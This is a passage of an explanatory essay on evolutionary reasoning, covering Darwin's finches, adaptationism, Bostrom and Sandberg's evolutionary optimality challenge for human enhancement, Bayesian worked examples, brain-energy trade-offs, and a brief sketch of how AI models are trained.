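# Evolutionary reasoning as a guide to human enhancement and to the design of artificial minds

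## What natural selection does, and three ways of reasoning from it

Evolutionary reasoning here means drawing conclusions about what people should do or expect from facts about how natural selection works and what it has produced. It appears in two debates that have little in common besides their reliance on this biology. One is about human enhancement, which means using interventions such as drugs or genetic changes to raise a capacity beyond its normal healthy range or add a new one. The other is about artificial intelligence. Before there were learning machines, natural selection was the only process that had produced a general intelligence, so people who want to know what to expect from AI often look to it.

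### A finch's beak

Few wild populations show natural selection as plainly as the medium ground finches of Daphne Major, a Galápagos island of less than 40 hectares. The species, one of the island's few resident birds, has a short, blunt beak and, according to the commentary *Every inch a finch*, eats mainly small, soft seeds. The biologists Peter and Rosemary Grant have followed these finches since 1973, ringing and measuring them and recording which ones survived and bred.

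The finches differ in beak size, and chicks tend to resemble their parents. In 1976 and 1977 a drought hit the island. The population fell from about 1,400 birds to a few hundred in just over two years, according to the Open University. The remaining seeds were mostly large and tough, and the review *Fluctuating selection* describes how only finches with unusually large and powerful beaks could eat them. Those birds survived more often, and their chicks inherited their large beaks. The average beak size on the island rose because the drought changed which birds were left to breed, even though no individual bird's beak changed.

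Natural selection is the process by which heritable traits that lead to more surviving offspring become more common over the generations. The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced it to three conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* sets out: individuals vary, offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble others, and different variants leave different numbers of offspring.

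The expected change in average beak size from one generation to the next is the difference between the average before the drought and the average among the survivors, multiplied by heritability, the share of the variation in a trait that comes from inherited differences. If the survivors' beaks are half a standard deviation larger than the original average, and heritability is 0.7, the next generation's beaks should be 0.35 standard deviations larger. Grant and Grant's *Unpredictable Evolution in a 30-Year Study of Darwin's Finches* (2002) puts the heritability of the finches' body and beak traits between 0.5 and 0.9. It compares predictions of this kind with what happened in ten cases, and reports a correlation of 0.83. Most of the selection it measures is much weaker than in the example above, below 0.15 standard deviations. *Community-wide genome sequencing reveals 30 years of Darwin's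 finch evolution* (Enbody, Sendell-Price and colleagues, 2023) analyzes the genomes of 3,955 finches from the island and identifies six places in the genome that account for 45% of the variation in this species' beak size. During a drought, the frequencies of the variants at those places shifted abruptly along with beak size.

Heavy rain in 1983 then brought back plants with small, soft seeds, which birds with smaller beaks handled better. Within a few years the population had more or less returned to where it started, at about a third of the speed of the original change. Even in a drought, large beaks are not always better. Uppsala University's *Genome study reveals 30 years of Darwin's finch evolution* (2023) reports that the species' beaks shrank over three decades, partly because smaller-beaked birds survived some droughts better and partly because genes came in from a smaller species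 through interbreeding. Grant and Grant concluded that they could predict evolution one generation ahead, from selection and inheritance, but that nobody in 1973 could have predicted what the finches would be like in 2001.

### Fitness, and the sense in which selection optimises

Fitness is the expected reproductive success that a trait or gene variant confers in a given environment. It is expected rather than actual success because even a well-equipped finch can die through bad luck. It also depends on the environment, which is why the same beak raised fitness in 1977 and lowered it after 1983. Health, strength and happiness matter to selection only so far as they affect reproduction.

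An animal can also spread its gene variants by helping relatives, who carry many of the same ones. Inclusive fitness counts these effects, weighting each relative's gain by relatedness, which is one half for full siblings. Suppose a variant leads an animal to forgo one offspring, which lets a full sister raise three more. The weighted gain is 3 × ½ = 1.5 and the loss is 1, so the variant tends to spread. The biologist W. D. Hamilton worked this out in the 1960s, and it explains a good deal of self-sacrifice in nature.

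An adaptation is a trait that a species has because selection favoured it, and it fits the conditions under which that happened. Those conditions are called the environment of evolutionary adaptedness or, more simply, the ancestral environment. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) stresses that the phrase means the whole set of pressures on a species' ancestors over recent evolutionary time, which for humans is at least the last 200,000 years, and not a particular place or date. Those pressures include parasites, courtship, foraging and violent neighbours, but not desk jobs or fast food.

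People often say that selection "optimises", which is partly right. Variants that raise fitness tend to spread, further improvements accumulate, and after enough rounds the result can look like the work of a brilliant engineer. Darwin treated the vertebrate eye as a hard case and argued that a light-sensitive patch can turn into an eye through many small changes, each of which helped the animal that had it.

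The same eye also shows the limits of selection as an optimiser. In vertebrates the nerve fibres of the retina run across its front, between the lens and the light-sensitive cells, and leave through a hole, which is the blind spot. An octopus has its fibres behind the light-sensitive cells and so has no blind spot. Physiologists have suggested some compensating benefits of the vertebrate layout, but the hole does nothing for vision, and an engineer designing an eye from scratch would leave it out. Selection works only on the variants that turn up, and it cannot favour a harmful variant for the sake of a later gain. A lineage would probably have to pass through many generations with worse sight before its retina was rewired.

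So selection optimises locally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Adaptationism* calls a trait locally optimal when it beats every alternative that would not require redefining the organism. Novick argues in *One Kind of Adaptationism* that selection may well explain why a species has one trait rather than the other available variants, but cannot explain why it lacks a variant that never appeared, or one that its development could never produce.

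Natural selection also has no purpose, and the organism's own good plays no part in it. The arithmetic for the finches does not include how it feels to starve. Some gene variants can spread without benefiting their carriers at all, even by helping them reproduce, because they end up in more than half of the carriers' eggs or sperm.

### Adaptations and by-products

A natural way to study a trait is to assume that it solves some problem and ask which one. Adaptationism is the family of views that treat traits as solutions that selection has found. The best-known attack on it is Gould and Lewontin's (1979) *The spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian paradigm*. A spandrel is the tapering triangular space left over where rounded arches meet beneath a dome. Anyone who puts a dome on arches gets spandrels, but in St Mark's in Venice the mosaics fill them so well that a visitor might think the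 architect wanted them for the pictures. Gould and Lewontin complained that their colleagues cut the organism up into separate traits and told an adaptive story about each, and that when a trait looked imperfect, they told a further story about trade-offs. Some traits, like spandrels, are by-products. Blood is red because of the chemistry of the molecule that carries oxygen, so there is no need to look for an advantage in the colour.

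Philosophers have since divided adaptationism into three claims. The empirical claim is that selection is powerful enough to explain most traits by itself. The methodological claim is that biologists should look for adaptation first, because that is the quickest way to find the true explanation, even when it isn't adaptation. The third claim is that explaining adaptation is the central task of biology. In principle, one can accept any of these without the others. Novick argues that in practice the first two always depend on the third, and that without it they become modest claims that critics of adaptationism could accept too.

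The empirical claim matters most in practice, because anyone who wants to know whether altering a trait is risky needs to know whether selection had been holding it in place. It is also less well supported than one might expect. Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober proposed to test it by asking, for many traits, whether a model containing only selection predicts the facts as well as a model that adds chance and developmental constraints. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry reports that they found only four analyses in the literature good enough to use. Most biologists do believe that adaptations are common, and hardly anyone doubts that the eye is one, but this doesn't justify assuming that any particular trait is an adaptation. For things like mood, ageing or the upper range of human intelligence, that assumption needs supporting evidence.

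### How an AI model is made

Comparing evolution with AI requires some idea of how engineers produce an AI model. The usual kind is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start out random, and so does the output. The training program feeds the network a stretch of text, has it assign a probability to every possible next word (strictly, word fragment), and computes a loss, which is high when the network gave a low probability to the word that actually came next. If the network gave that word 20%, the standard loss is −ln 0.20, or about 1.61; at 25% it would be 1.39. The program then uses calculus to compute the gradient, which shows whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. In a process called gradient descent, it moves all the weights a small step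 in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the procedure with the next stretch of text, through trillions of words.

The resulting model is good at continuing text but not yet much use as an assistant. Developers therefore add reward-based training, called reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a task, and a scorer rates them. The scorer is often a second network that has learned to imitate people's ratings, or an automatic check, such as whether a piece of software passes its tests. The algorithm then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring kinds of output more probable. Developers choose the data, the objective and the scorer, but they do not write the behaviour itself and can read only a little of it from the finished weights. In this respect training resembles evolution, in which a process with a simple criterion also produced something complicated that nobody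 had specified. Later sections consider how far the similarity goes.

### Three uses of evolution

People appeal to evolution in these debates for three different purposes, and the appeals involve different kinds of inference.

We can treat evolution as the designer of a body that we might want to alter. Suppose someone proposes a drug that halves the need for sleep. A skeptic could reply that selection had a very long time to shorten sleep and did not do so, which suggests a drawback we have not noticed. Bostrom and colleagues turn this reply into a general question, the evolutionary optimality challenge: if the change would be an improvement, why have we not already evolved that way? This reasoning takes the existence of a trait as grounds for a presumption against changing it. Specific information can override the presumption, such as evidence that the trait is a by-product or that the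 drawback mattered only on the savannah.

Evolution can also serve as a precedent for producing minds. It provides a very strong existence proof, since a process without foresight produced human intelligence out of ordinary matter. People also argue by analogy, inferring from the way human intelligence arose how hard artificial intelligence will be to build, how suddenly it might improve, or whether it will have the goals its makers trained it to have. These analogies are only as good as the likeness between the two processes in the respects that matter, and they rest on a single case.

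Finally, evolution may act on AI systems themselves. This argument needs neither a presumption nor an analogy. Lewontin's conditions do not require genes or living bodies, so the theory applies directly to AI systems if they vary, if new ones resemble the old ones they derive from, and if some kinds are copied more than others. The argument is close to a deduction, so the main task is to show that its premises are true. However, philosophers have argued for decades about whether the theory really covers things like cultural fashions. And even if selection does act on AI systems, that fact alone is little guide to its strength or direction. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on natural selection, for example, describes populations that satisfy the conditions but do not change, because selection holds several variants in balance.

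When people confuse these uses, they apply objections to the wrong one. The warning about by-products seriously weakens a presumption in favour of the human body as it is, but it doesn't show that AI companies won't end up selecting for systems that sell. Similarly, the objection that gradient descent is nothing like reproduction is relevant to the analogy, but not to whether it is safe to sleep less.

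### The wisdom of nature in public debate

The idea of evolution as designer had reached official documents by 2003, when the President's Council on Bioethics, which advised George W. Bush, published *Beyond Therapy*, a report on using biotechnology to enhance healthy people. The report describes the human body and mind as "delicately balanced as a result of eons of gradual and exacting evolution", and concludes that any ill-considered attempt to improve them almost certainly puts them at risk. In the Council's view, a doctor who treats a disease assists the body's own powers of healing, while a bioengineer who goes beyond treatment has only his own will to guide him.

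The warning against "ill-considered" attempts is hard to disagree with but not very informative, because the dispute is about which attempts are ill-considered. The Council worried less about safety than about hubris, a failure to appreciate that human powers are in large part a gift. It says in the same chapter that the bigger ethical questions remain even if the techniques are safe. But the Council also saw the difficulty with this view. Nature's gifts include smallpox, cancer and malaria, whose parasite is also a product of long and exacting evolution, so respect for what is given is not enough to decide which gifts to keep.

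Bostrom and colleagues suspect that much of the unease about "playing God" is practical caution expressed in moral terms. People have seen clever interventions in complicated systems go wrong, and they are right to remember it. If so, it is sensible to treat the unease as a practical concern and ask, for each proposed change, what selection was trading off against what, and whether we would still want to make the same trade.

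## The evolutionary optimality challenge, premise by premise

### Two versions of the question

To find out what selection was trading off, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, pose a question about any intervention that "would result in an enhancement". They ask, "why have we not already evolved to be that way?" In the 2021 revision, which Springer later published, Bostrom and colleagues ask this of a "beneficial enhancement". The added word matters because an enhancement only has to raise or add a capacity, and the result may be worthless. Their example is sweat glands that respond to heat with more sweat than any healthy person produces. Our failure to evolve something useless needs no special explanation, so the question is only puzzling for changes that would do us good.

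The evolutionary optimality challenge draws on the record of medicine. A doctor who treats a disease is repairing something that used to work, and even repairs often go wrong. Health authorities have recommended drugs and diets based on large clinical trials, then later found them harmful. Improving a body that already works should be harder still, particularly with weaker evidence. Bostrom and Sandberg compare evolution to a surpassingly great engineer whose work we could hardly hope to improve. They use this metaphor to find where it fails, because in those places a much less capable engineer might still make improvements.

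There are three answers to the challenge, and each can be illustrated by a mechanic who improves a car he could never have designed. The first is a changed trade-off, where the balance that selection reached no longer suits present conditions. Similarly, a mechanic who knows the roads are icy can fit suitable tyres to a car designed for other conditions. The second is value discordance, where the trait is good by our standards but would not have raised fitness, just as a mechanic who wants rainwater can turn a BMW into a crude rain barrel. The third is a limit of selection, where selection could not produce the trait or has not had time to, just as a mechanic with the right tool can do things that even a brilliant engineer could not do without it.

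The category labels changed between the versions, but the categories are nearly the same. "Changed tradeoffs" became "altered tradeoffs" and "evolutionary restrictions" became "evolutionary incapacity", while "value discordance" stayed as it was. "Incapacity" is slightly misleading, since it also covers useful traits that selection was able to produce but hadn't finished spreading.

The 2008 paper also describes a proposed enhancement as a pair, (α, A), where α is the intervention, such as a drug, and A is the trait it is meant to produce, such as better memory. The challenge concerns only A, so even if we had an excellent explanation of why humans never evolved better memories, the drug might still damage the liver.

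### The argument behind the question

The question draws its force from an argument. Suppose someone proposes to give people a trait that they lack and claims that it would be good for them. A skeptic can reason as follows:

1. The trait would have raised fitness in the ancestral environment.
2. Selection could have reached it, using the variants that turned up and by steps that each helped at the time.
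3. Selection had enough time to spread it.
4. So we should already have it.

We don't have it, so at least one of the premises is probably false. We can't be certain, because luck plays a part in evolution. A useful new variant can vanish if its first few carriers happen to die young. The proponent's challenge is to say which premise fails and why.

Someone who appeals to a limit of selection denies that selection could have produced the trait, or that it had time to. Someone who gives either of the other two answers denies that the trait would have raised our ancestors' fitness. The skeptic infers that it would have from the proponent's own claim that the trait is good, by assuming that what is good for people today also raises their fitness today, and that what raises fitness today would have raised it on the savannah. Proponents who appeal to value discordance reject the first assumption.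 Contraception, for example, can be good for people while lowering their fitness. Those who appeal to a changed trade-off reject the second assumption.

The trait may also have failed to raise ancestral fitness because it has a drawback that nobody has noticed, and that may be as bad for us as it was for our ancestors. This is the possibility that worries the skeptic. Bostrom and colleagues discuss a pill that appears to improve long-term memory. Suppose selection could have given us better memories and had plenty of time to do so, and that no relevant trade-off has changed. Then we should expect the pill to have some effect that reduces fitness. If we can identify the effect, and we either like it or find it acceptable in exchange for better memory, we have met the challenge. If we have no idea what it is, it could be a serious illness that takes years to appear, or a slow decline in some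 faculty that nobody connects with the pill. Bostrom and colleagues mention the "Doogie" mice, which scientists genetically engineered to have better memories and which turned out to be more sensitive to pain.

So if natural selection had the means and the time to produce a trait we lack, we should expect that the trait would have reduced fitness in some way. We then need to find out whether we would mind that disadvantage.

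### Where an inquirer can end up

Bostrom and colleagues describe four positions someone might be in after trying to answer the challenge, and give different advice for each.

We may have no plausible idea why humans lack the trait. Drugs such as modafinil, for example, let people stay awake longer. Sleep partly serves to save energy, which matters less now that food is plentiful, but it also has other functions that researchers understand poorly. In such cases, "The Wisdom of Nature" recommends great caution and a careful watch for subtle side effects. It calls this a weak recommendation, which other evidence can outweigh, such as a long record of successful use or good results in a sufficiently similar animal.

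The advice is much firmer when we do understand the evolutionary factors and they count against the change. A drug that permanently abolished all pain is an example. Pain keeps people from walking on a broken ankle, which is as useful in a city as it was on the savannah. Selection could presumably have made us less sensitive, since people already differ in how much pain they feel. Sound ankles also serve our own goals as well as reproductive fitness. None of the three answers applies, so there is strong reason to think the drug would backfire.

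There will often be several plausible accounts that can't all be true. "The Wisdom of Nature" says we can be encouraged if the change looks safe on all of them. If it looks safe on some and dangerous on others, we have an ordinary decision under uncertainty, and we can gamble, find out more or try something else. Suppose a drug would cut sleep by two hours a night. Perhaps sleep mostly saves energy, in which case the drug is worth 10 on some scale of benefit. Perhaps the brain does essential maintenance during sleep, in which case the drug is worth −30. If we give the energy account a probability of 60%, taking the drug has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 30 = −6, so we shouldn't take it. But if a study could settle which account was right, we would take the drug only in the favourable case. The expected value of doing the study first would then be 0.6 × 10 = 6, minus the cost of the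 study, so research can be worthwhile even when taking the drug without it isn't.

Finally, the inquirer may find a convincing explanation of why we would lack the trait even if it were good for us. The ability to digest milk sugar in adulthood has been spreading for only 5,000 to 10,000 years, and about 35% of the world's adults have it. A pill that supplies the missing enzyme therefore arouses no suspicion. Bostrom and colleagues call this a green light, meaning only that it removes the evolutionary reason for pessimism while all the ordinary reasons for care remain.

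There might be two reasons why selection did not produce the trait, a harmless one that we found and a harmful one that we missed. The authors accept this but say that the warning still lapses once we have a sufficient explanation. They are right, and numbers make the reason easier to see.

### How much the absence of a trait should count

Suppose that, before considering evolution, we give a proposed enhancement a 30% chance of being beneficial on balance. Suppose also that if it is beneficial, there is only a 10% chance that natural selection would have failed to produce it. If it is not beneficial, we can assume that humans would lack it. These figures are invented, but the same reasoning applies with other figures.

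Imagine 1,000 proposals like this one. In 300 of them the trait is beneficial, and humans would lack it in 30 of those. In the other 700 it is not beneficial, and humans lack it in every case. We know that humans lack the trait we are considering, so our proposal is one of 730, of which 30 are beneficial. By Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the chance that it is beneficial is

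0.3 × 0.1 / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 1) ≈ 0.04.

The probability has fallen from 30% to about 4% just because we don't already have the trait.

Suppose we answer the challenge by learning that no sequence of small steps could have led to the trait, so humans would lack it whether or not it was beneficial. Its absence is then no evidence either way, so we count all 1,000 proposals again. Of these, 300 are beneficial, and the probability returns to 30%. One such explanation is therefore enough to cancel the warning. It doesn't show that the proposal is beneficial, though, because the probability never rises above where it started, and seven in ten proposals are still bad. The proposal may well have an unknown harmful effect, but the 30% already accounts for that chance.

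The result depends heavily on the assumed 10% chance that selection misses a beneficial trait. For that chance to be 10%, the three premises of the skeptic's argument must all hold 90% of the time, so each must have a probability of about 96.5%, given the ones before it. That is a lot of confidence to have in claims about prehistory. If each has a probability of 80%, they all hold only about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51), and the trait's absence lowers the probability that it would be beneficial from 30% to about 17%, which is still a warning but a much milder one. The chance of a miss must also vary a great deal from trait to trait. It should be low for resistance to a common ancestral infection, which was always useful, and high for skill at algebra.

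If the 30% starting figure comes from the success rate of past enhancements, applying the evolutionary discount to it would count the same evidence twice. Those enhancements were attempts to give people traits they lacked, so their success rate already reflects whatever we can infer from the lack of a trait.

### Naturalness, the status quo and Chesterton's fence

The challenge concerns the odds that a change will turn out well by our own standards, not whether the change is natural. Bostrom and colleagues observe that many people prefer natural remedies and supplements and distrust unnatural ones, but the challenge doesn't support this preference. A herbal extract that sharpened memory would face the same challenge as a synthetic drug with the same effect. Contraceptives are among the most unnatural medical interventions, yet they readily meet the challenge, because it is easy to explain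 why selection never favoured a way to switch off reproduction at will.

Status quo bias is a different mistake, the irrational preference for a state of affairs merely because it is the existing one. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord devised the reversal test in 2006 to expose it. Suppose someone thinks it would be bad if people had better memories. We then ask her whether it would also be bad if they had worse ones. If she says yes, she must believe that the present level is at or near the best available. That would be a remarkable coincidence, given all the levels human memory might have had, so she owes us a reason. If she has none, we should suspect status quo bias.

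Evolution could explain why our current memory is better for us than a stronger or weaker one. Selection may have balanced the benefits of a good memory against its drawbacks, and that balance may still suit us. Someone who fails the reversal test can make this argument, and the three answers to the evolutionary optimality challenge can be used to check whether it succeeds for a given trait. If conditions have changed, or if fitness and our own good diverge, they will need another reason to prefer the trait as it is.

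The closest analogue to the challenge is Chesterton's fence, a comparison Bostrom and colleagues make themselves. In a 1929 book, G. K. Chesterton imagined a reformer who finds a fence across a road, sees no use for it and wants to remove it. Chesterton would not let him do so until he had found out what the fence was for. Likewise, anyone who wants to alter a human trait should first try to learn why it is there. But a fence is better evidence of a purpose than a trait is, because someone must have had a reason to build it, while a trait may be a by-product that serves no purpose. Chesterton's rule is also stricter. It forbids removing the fence until its use is known, whereas Bostrom and colleagues would allow a careful removal if similar removals had always gone well. Finally, most proposed enhancements would add something rather than remove it, so the more common question is why evolution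 has not already added it.

### Powell and Buchanan's critique

The philosophers Russell Powell and Allen Buchanan think this reasoning starts from a mistaken premise. Their article *Breaking evolution's chains* (2011) first attacks the idea that natural selection resembles a master engineer whose designs are functionally and morally optimal. In an interview quoted in The New Atlantis, Buchanan attributes this idea to opponents of enhancement generally and calls it a "rosy pre-Darwinian view" of nature. Powell and Buchanan argue that evolution works under severe constraints and that deliberate genetic modification could escape many of them. They conclude that the way living things actually work gives us good moral reason to pursue such modification.

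But caution doesn't require belief in a master engineer. The Dish's *Should We Hack Our Biology?* (2012) quotes a reply to Buchanan by Brendan Foht, a critic of enhancement. Foht says that conservatives oppose social engineering without supposing that anyone designed society perfectly. They see customs as slowly accumulated knowledge and have noticed how badly past attempts to redesign society went. He doubts that we would do much better with biology, which is far more complex. This is a fair point about caution in general, but it applies equally to every intervention, good or bad, so it can't help us choose between them. It also makes evolution sound more like custom than it is, because people can keep a custom that makes their lives better, while selection favors whatever leaves more offspring.

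Bostrom and Sandberg also reject the picture of evolution as a master engineer, so less of the critique applies to them. Powell and Buchanan make two objections to an attempt to base cautious rules for enhancement on the history of adaptations.

One problem with the evolutionary optimality challenge is that it presupposes strong adaptationism, the view that selection is powerful enough to have made most traits close to optimal. Without that view, the absence of a trait gives us no clear reason to worry, since selection may never have influenced whether we have it.

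The other objection concerns the word "function". Many philosophers of biology take a trait's function to be the effect for which selection favoured it. Ron Amundson and George Lauder call this the trait's selected effect and contrast it with its causal role, which is what the trait contributes to the working of the organism, whatever its history. They argue that some research in evolutionary biology needs the concept of a causal role. Someone planning to alter a trait needs to know its causal role, because that is what the alteration will disturb. Powell and Buchanan object that the selected effect is only indirect and possibly misleading evidence of the causal role.

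Literate people, for example, recognise written words using a particular patch of visual cortex. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, and for most of that time few people could read, so selection cannot have shaped the patch for reading. A scientist who knew everything about the patch's evolutionary history and nothing about its present use might expect that altering it would affect how people recognise objects or faces, but she would have no reason to predict that it would impair their reading.

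A trait's history is therefore useful but incomplete evidence, because we can't learn all of the trait's effects from it. If selection maintained a trait for a certain effect until quite recently, the trait probably still has that effect, and someone who alters the trait should expect to lose some of it.

Powell and Buchanan would replace evolutionary history with criteria based on causal relations in ontogeny, the development of an individual from egg to adult. This means asking what a gene or tissue does as the body grows, what else depends on it, and how far the effects of a change would spread.

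Infants make lactase, the enzyme in the milk pill, in the lining of the small intestine, where it splits milk sugar. Most people make much less of it as they grow up. A treatment that kept production going would prolong something the body had already done for years, in one place and for one job. That is a reason to expect few side effects, even if the usual explanation for why production falls is wrong. The gene Sonic hedgehog, by contrast, helps lay out the embryo's brain, face and limbs, and much of later development depends on it. Changing it could damage many parts of the body, even if we had a convincing account of its evolution.

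These criteria have the advantage of dealing directly with what an intervention will do, but they require knowledge we mostly lack for the traits people would most like to enhance. Memory, mood and intelligence depend on many genes, each with a small effect that varies with the person's other genes and surroundings. Bostrom and colleagues agree that a complete account of the relevant mechanisms would make their challenge unnecessary, but they don't expect to have one in the foreseeable future.

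The two camps also agree more than their rhetoric suggests. In a book chapter with the same title as their article, Powell and Buchanan (2011) grant that appeals to the wisdom of nature contain some truth, and they call for suitable rules of caution for genetic modification. The camps disagree mostly about what those rules should be based on.

### False alarms and false green lights

Bostrom and colleagues reply that the challenge is a way of finding where evolution is not optimal, and that they never assumed it was. They add that anyone who overrates evolution errs on the safe side. A proposal that such a person approves has passed an unfairly hard test, so we should be all the more confident in it. The drawback of overrating evolution is a higher rate of false alarms.

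The invented figures illustrate this. Suppose selection would in fact have missed a beneficial trait about half the time, but we assume it would have missed it only one time in ten. If we can't explain why the trait is absent, we will give the proposal a 4% chance of being beneficial when we should give it 17%. If we have a good explanation, the mistake makes no difference, because the probability is 30% on either assumption.

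False alarms have drawbacks, though. If researchers use the challenge only to decide how closely to watch a trial, a false alarm leads to some extra monitoring. But "The Wisdom of Nature" also suggests using it to nominate promising candidates. A wrongly rejected candidate may then never reach a trial, and nobody will discover the error.

The reply addresses only people who overestimate the general power of selection. A worse problem is that adaptationism can also lead people to invent a purpose for a particular trait that never had one, which can make an enhancement seem promising when it isn't.

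Suppose a company sells a drug that makes people less distractible. Asked why we haven't evolved to concentrate better, the company says that distractibility was an adaptation that helped our ancestors notice predators. Office workers don't face predators, so the company concludes that the trade-off has changed and the drug should be safe. But suppose distractibility was never an adaptation, and is merely a by-product of the way the brain takes in new information quickly. We need to learn quickly as much as our ancestors did, and the drug would interfere with that. The company's false explanation would then have made a harmful drug seem safe.

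The example is realistic, since Bostrom and colleagues themselves suggest that distractibility may have been adaptive in the ancestral environment, when people had to watch for predators and enemies. They use the idea to explain why drugs that sharpen focus could be worth having, though they hedge it with "may" and acknowledge that such drugs reduce more relaxed and wandering thought. Still, a story like this is much easier to think of than to test, and Gould and Lewontin's complaint about adaptive storytelling applies more strongly when the story is used to promote something.

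The paper's rules offer a partial remedy. We can add the possibility that a trait is a by-product to the list of rival accounts, and give each account only as much weight as the evidence supports. Suppose we give the predator story a 50% chance of being true. If it is true, humans would lack better concentration whether or not it was good for them. If it is false, selection would have missed a beneficial trait only one time in ten. The average chance of a miss is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55, and the probability that the drug is beneficial is about 19%. A story we only half believe should therefore restore only part of the confidence in the drug that the challenge removed.

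Independent evidence can help readers judge how far to believe the story. Bostrom and Sandberg point out that selection leaves detectable marks in the genome. For instance, a beneficial mutation that spreads rapidly changes the population's genetic diversity, and researchers can detect this change if the mutation spread within about the last 250,000 years. Such a mark is good evidence that selection acted on a gene, but researchers can rarely tell from it why selection favoured the gene, and the green light depends on that part of the story.

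### History, mechanism and trials

Bostrom and Sandberg describe the challenge as a complement to clinical trials, useful for picking out candidate drugs and for judging whether a good trial result is likely to last. Nobody in this debate proposes approving a drug on evolutionary grounds alone.

A well-run trial tests the intervention itself, so it can reveal that a memory drug harms the liver, which reasoning about the evolution of memory could not. But researchers can only record the effects they measure, in the people who enrol, for as long as the trial lasts. If a drug seriously harms one user in 10,000 and 3,000 people take it in a trial, there is a 74% chance that none of them suffers the harm (0.9999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74). The risk of missing such a harm may be tolerable for a drug that treats a deadly disease, but it is more troubling for one that millions of healthy people might take.

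How confident we should be in an intervention after a trial also depends on how plausible it was beforehand. Suppose that trials come out favourably for 80% of beneficial interventions and 10% of the others. A favourable result then multiplies the odds of benefit by eight. If nobody can explain why humans lack the trait, and we therefore start with a 4% probability of benefit, the result raises it to 25%. If we have a good explanation and start at 30%, the same result raises it to about 77%. In the first case, the sensible response is probably another, longer trial.

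Knowing how a drug or trait works can suggest harms that neither evolutionary history nor a short trial would reveal. For example, it may show that a drug acts on a receptor found all over the body, which points to harms nobody had thought to look for. But working out the mechanism of a complex trait can take decades, and the account may still leave out what matters most. Evolutionary history is the easiest of the three kinds of evidence to obtain and usually the vaguest. It is particularly useful because it can give researchers grounds to suspect a hidden drawback before anyone has observed one, and sometimes a hint about where to look. A researcher who took the challenge seriously would test whether a memory drug improved memory and also look for what it made worse. Given the findings in the Doogie mice, she would certainly measure pain.

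## When the trade-offs have changed

Sometimes we know what drawback a trait would have had for our ancestors, and that drawback no longer matters. Selection tends to hold a trait near the level where a little more of it would do as much harm as good to reproduction. That level depends on conditions, and human conditions have changed much faster than human genes. An enhancement meets the challenge through a changed trade-off if it would have lowered fitness in the ancestral environment, but some identifiable change since then has reduced its drawbacks or increased its benefits enough to make it worth having now.

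### New resources and new demands

Bostrom and colleagues describe two ways trade-offs can change. First, a new resource reduces the drawbacks of a trait. Plentiful food is the main example, and they also list obstetric care, temperature control, protection from physical threats and easier access to information. Second, a new demand changes how useful a trait is. Skill with numbers and written words is far more valuable than it once was, while a thick layer of fat is less useful to someone who can buy food all winter.

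As a toy example, suppose that x units of a trait bring a benefit of 12x and a burden of 2x², so that each extra unit adds more burden than the last. The best level is 3, where the benefit exceeds the burden by 18. The best level rises to 6 if a new resource halves the burden to x², or if a new demand doubles the benefit to 24x while the burden stays at 2x². In both cases, people who still have 3 units would gain from having more, but they can overshoot. With the halved burden, 9 units are worth exactly as much as 3 (a net benefit of 27 in each case), and anything above 9 is worse than staying at 3.

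Someone who argues that a trade-off has changed has to say which condition changed and in which direction, and then explain why the change moves the best balance for this particular trait. Pointing out that we no longer live on the savannah isn't enough. Such arguments most often go wrong at the last step, because a trait can have several drawbacks and the change may affect only one of them. For example, Bostrom and Sandberg suggest that the immune system may be less active than would now be ideal, because fighting infection takes a lot of energy. A person's metabolic rate rises by 13% for each degree of fever. We can get that energy more easily than our ancestors could. But an overactive immune system can also attack the body's own tissues, and having more food doesn't reduce that risk.

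### Energy for the brain

The brain is the best-documented case of an organ that needs a lot of energy. It makes up about 2% of an adult's body mass but uses about 20% of the body's energy, or some 400 kilocalories a day according to *The Natural Science Underlying Big History*. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* reports that the brain uses 3–4% of resting energy in most mammals and about 8% in monkeys and apes. The same review notes that humans don't have a higher overall resting metabolism to go with their large brains, so the extra energy must come from other uses.

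In children, the brain's energy seems to come partly out of growth. *A model for brain life history evolution* reproduces the slow growth of childhood by assuming that the body has a fixed energy budget and must build and run a brain before much energy can go to anything else. Brain and muscle can also compete from minute to minute. In *A trade-off between cognitive and physical performance*, people who did a mental and a physical task at the same time got worse at both, and their physical power fell more than their mental performance. The experiment doesn't show how this competition affected our ancestors.

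Newborns spend a much larger share of their energy on the brain, but published figures vary. Bostrom and colleagues give 60% and the subplate review gives 87%, though both cite the same 1986 publication. *Sexual and Metabolic Differences in Hippocampal Evolution* gives more than 50%. Even at the age of five, the share is 44% according to the subplate review. For most of human history, the energy for a newborn's brain had to come from a mother who might not have had enough to eat herself.

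Suppose some change made an adult's brain use 10% more energy, or 40 kilocalories a day. Over a lean season of two months, this adds up to 2,400 kilocalories, more than a day's food for many people. A forager who was already short of food could die or lose her next pregnancy as a result. Today, half a slice of bread would meet the extra daily need. This is why Bostrom and colleagues give a green light to three hypothetical interventions: one that moderately increases brain growth before birth, one that slightly prolongs it in infancy, and one that makes more mental energy available.

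The argument gets the direction right, but it has two weaknesses. First, the gain is uncertain. Bostrom and colleagues put the correlation between brain size and cognitive capacity at about 0.4, so differences in size account for about 16% of the variation in capacity. We also can't infer from a correlation between people what would happen if we enlarged a given person's brain. Second, food may no longer limit the brain. Bostrom and colleagues cite experiments in which raising blood glucose improved performance on demanding tasks, which suggests that fuel can run short. But *From a Demand-Based to a Supply-Limited Framework of Brain Metabolism* proposes that the brain's energy use depends on how much energy can be delivered to it. If the blood vessels set that limit, eating more won't raise it.

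### Heads and birth canals

A bigger brain needed more energy and also made birth more dangerous. A baby's head has to pass through its mother's pelvis, and walking upright limits how wide the pelvis can be. Before modern medicine, a head that got stuck could kill both of them. Humans could have evolved to do more of their brain growth after birth, but a longer childhood was also far more dangerous then than it is now.

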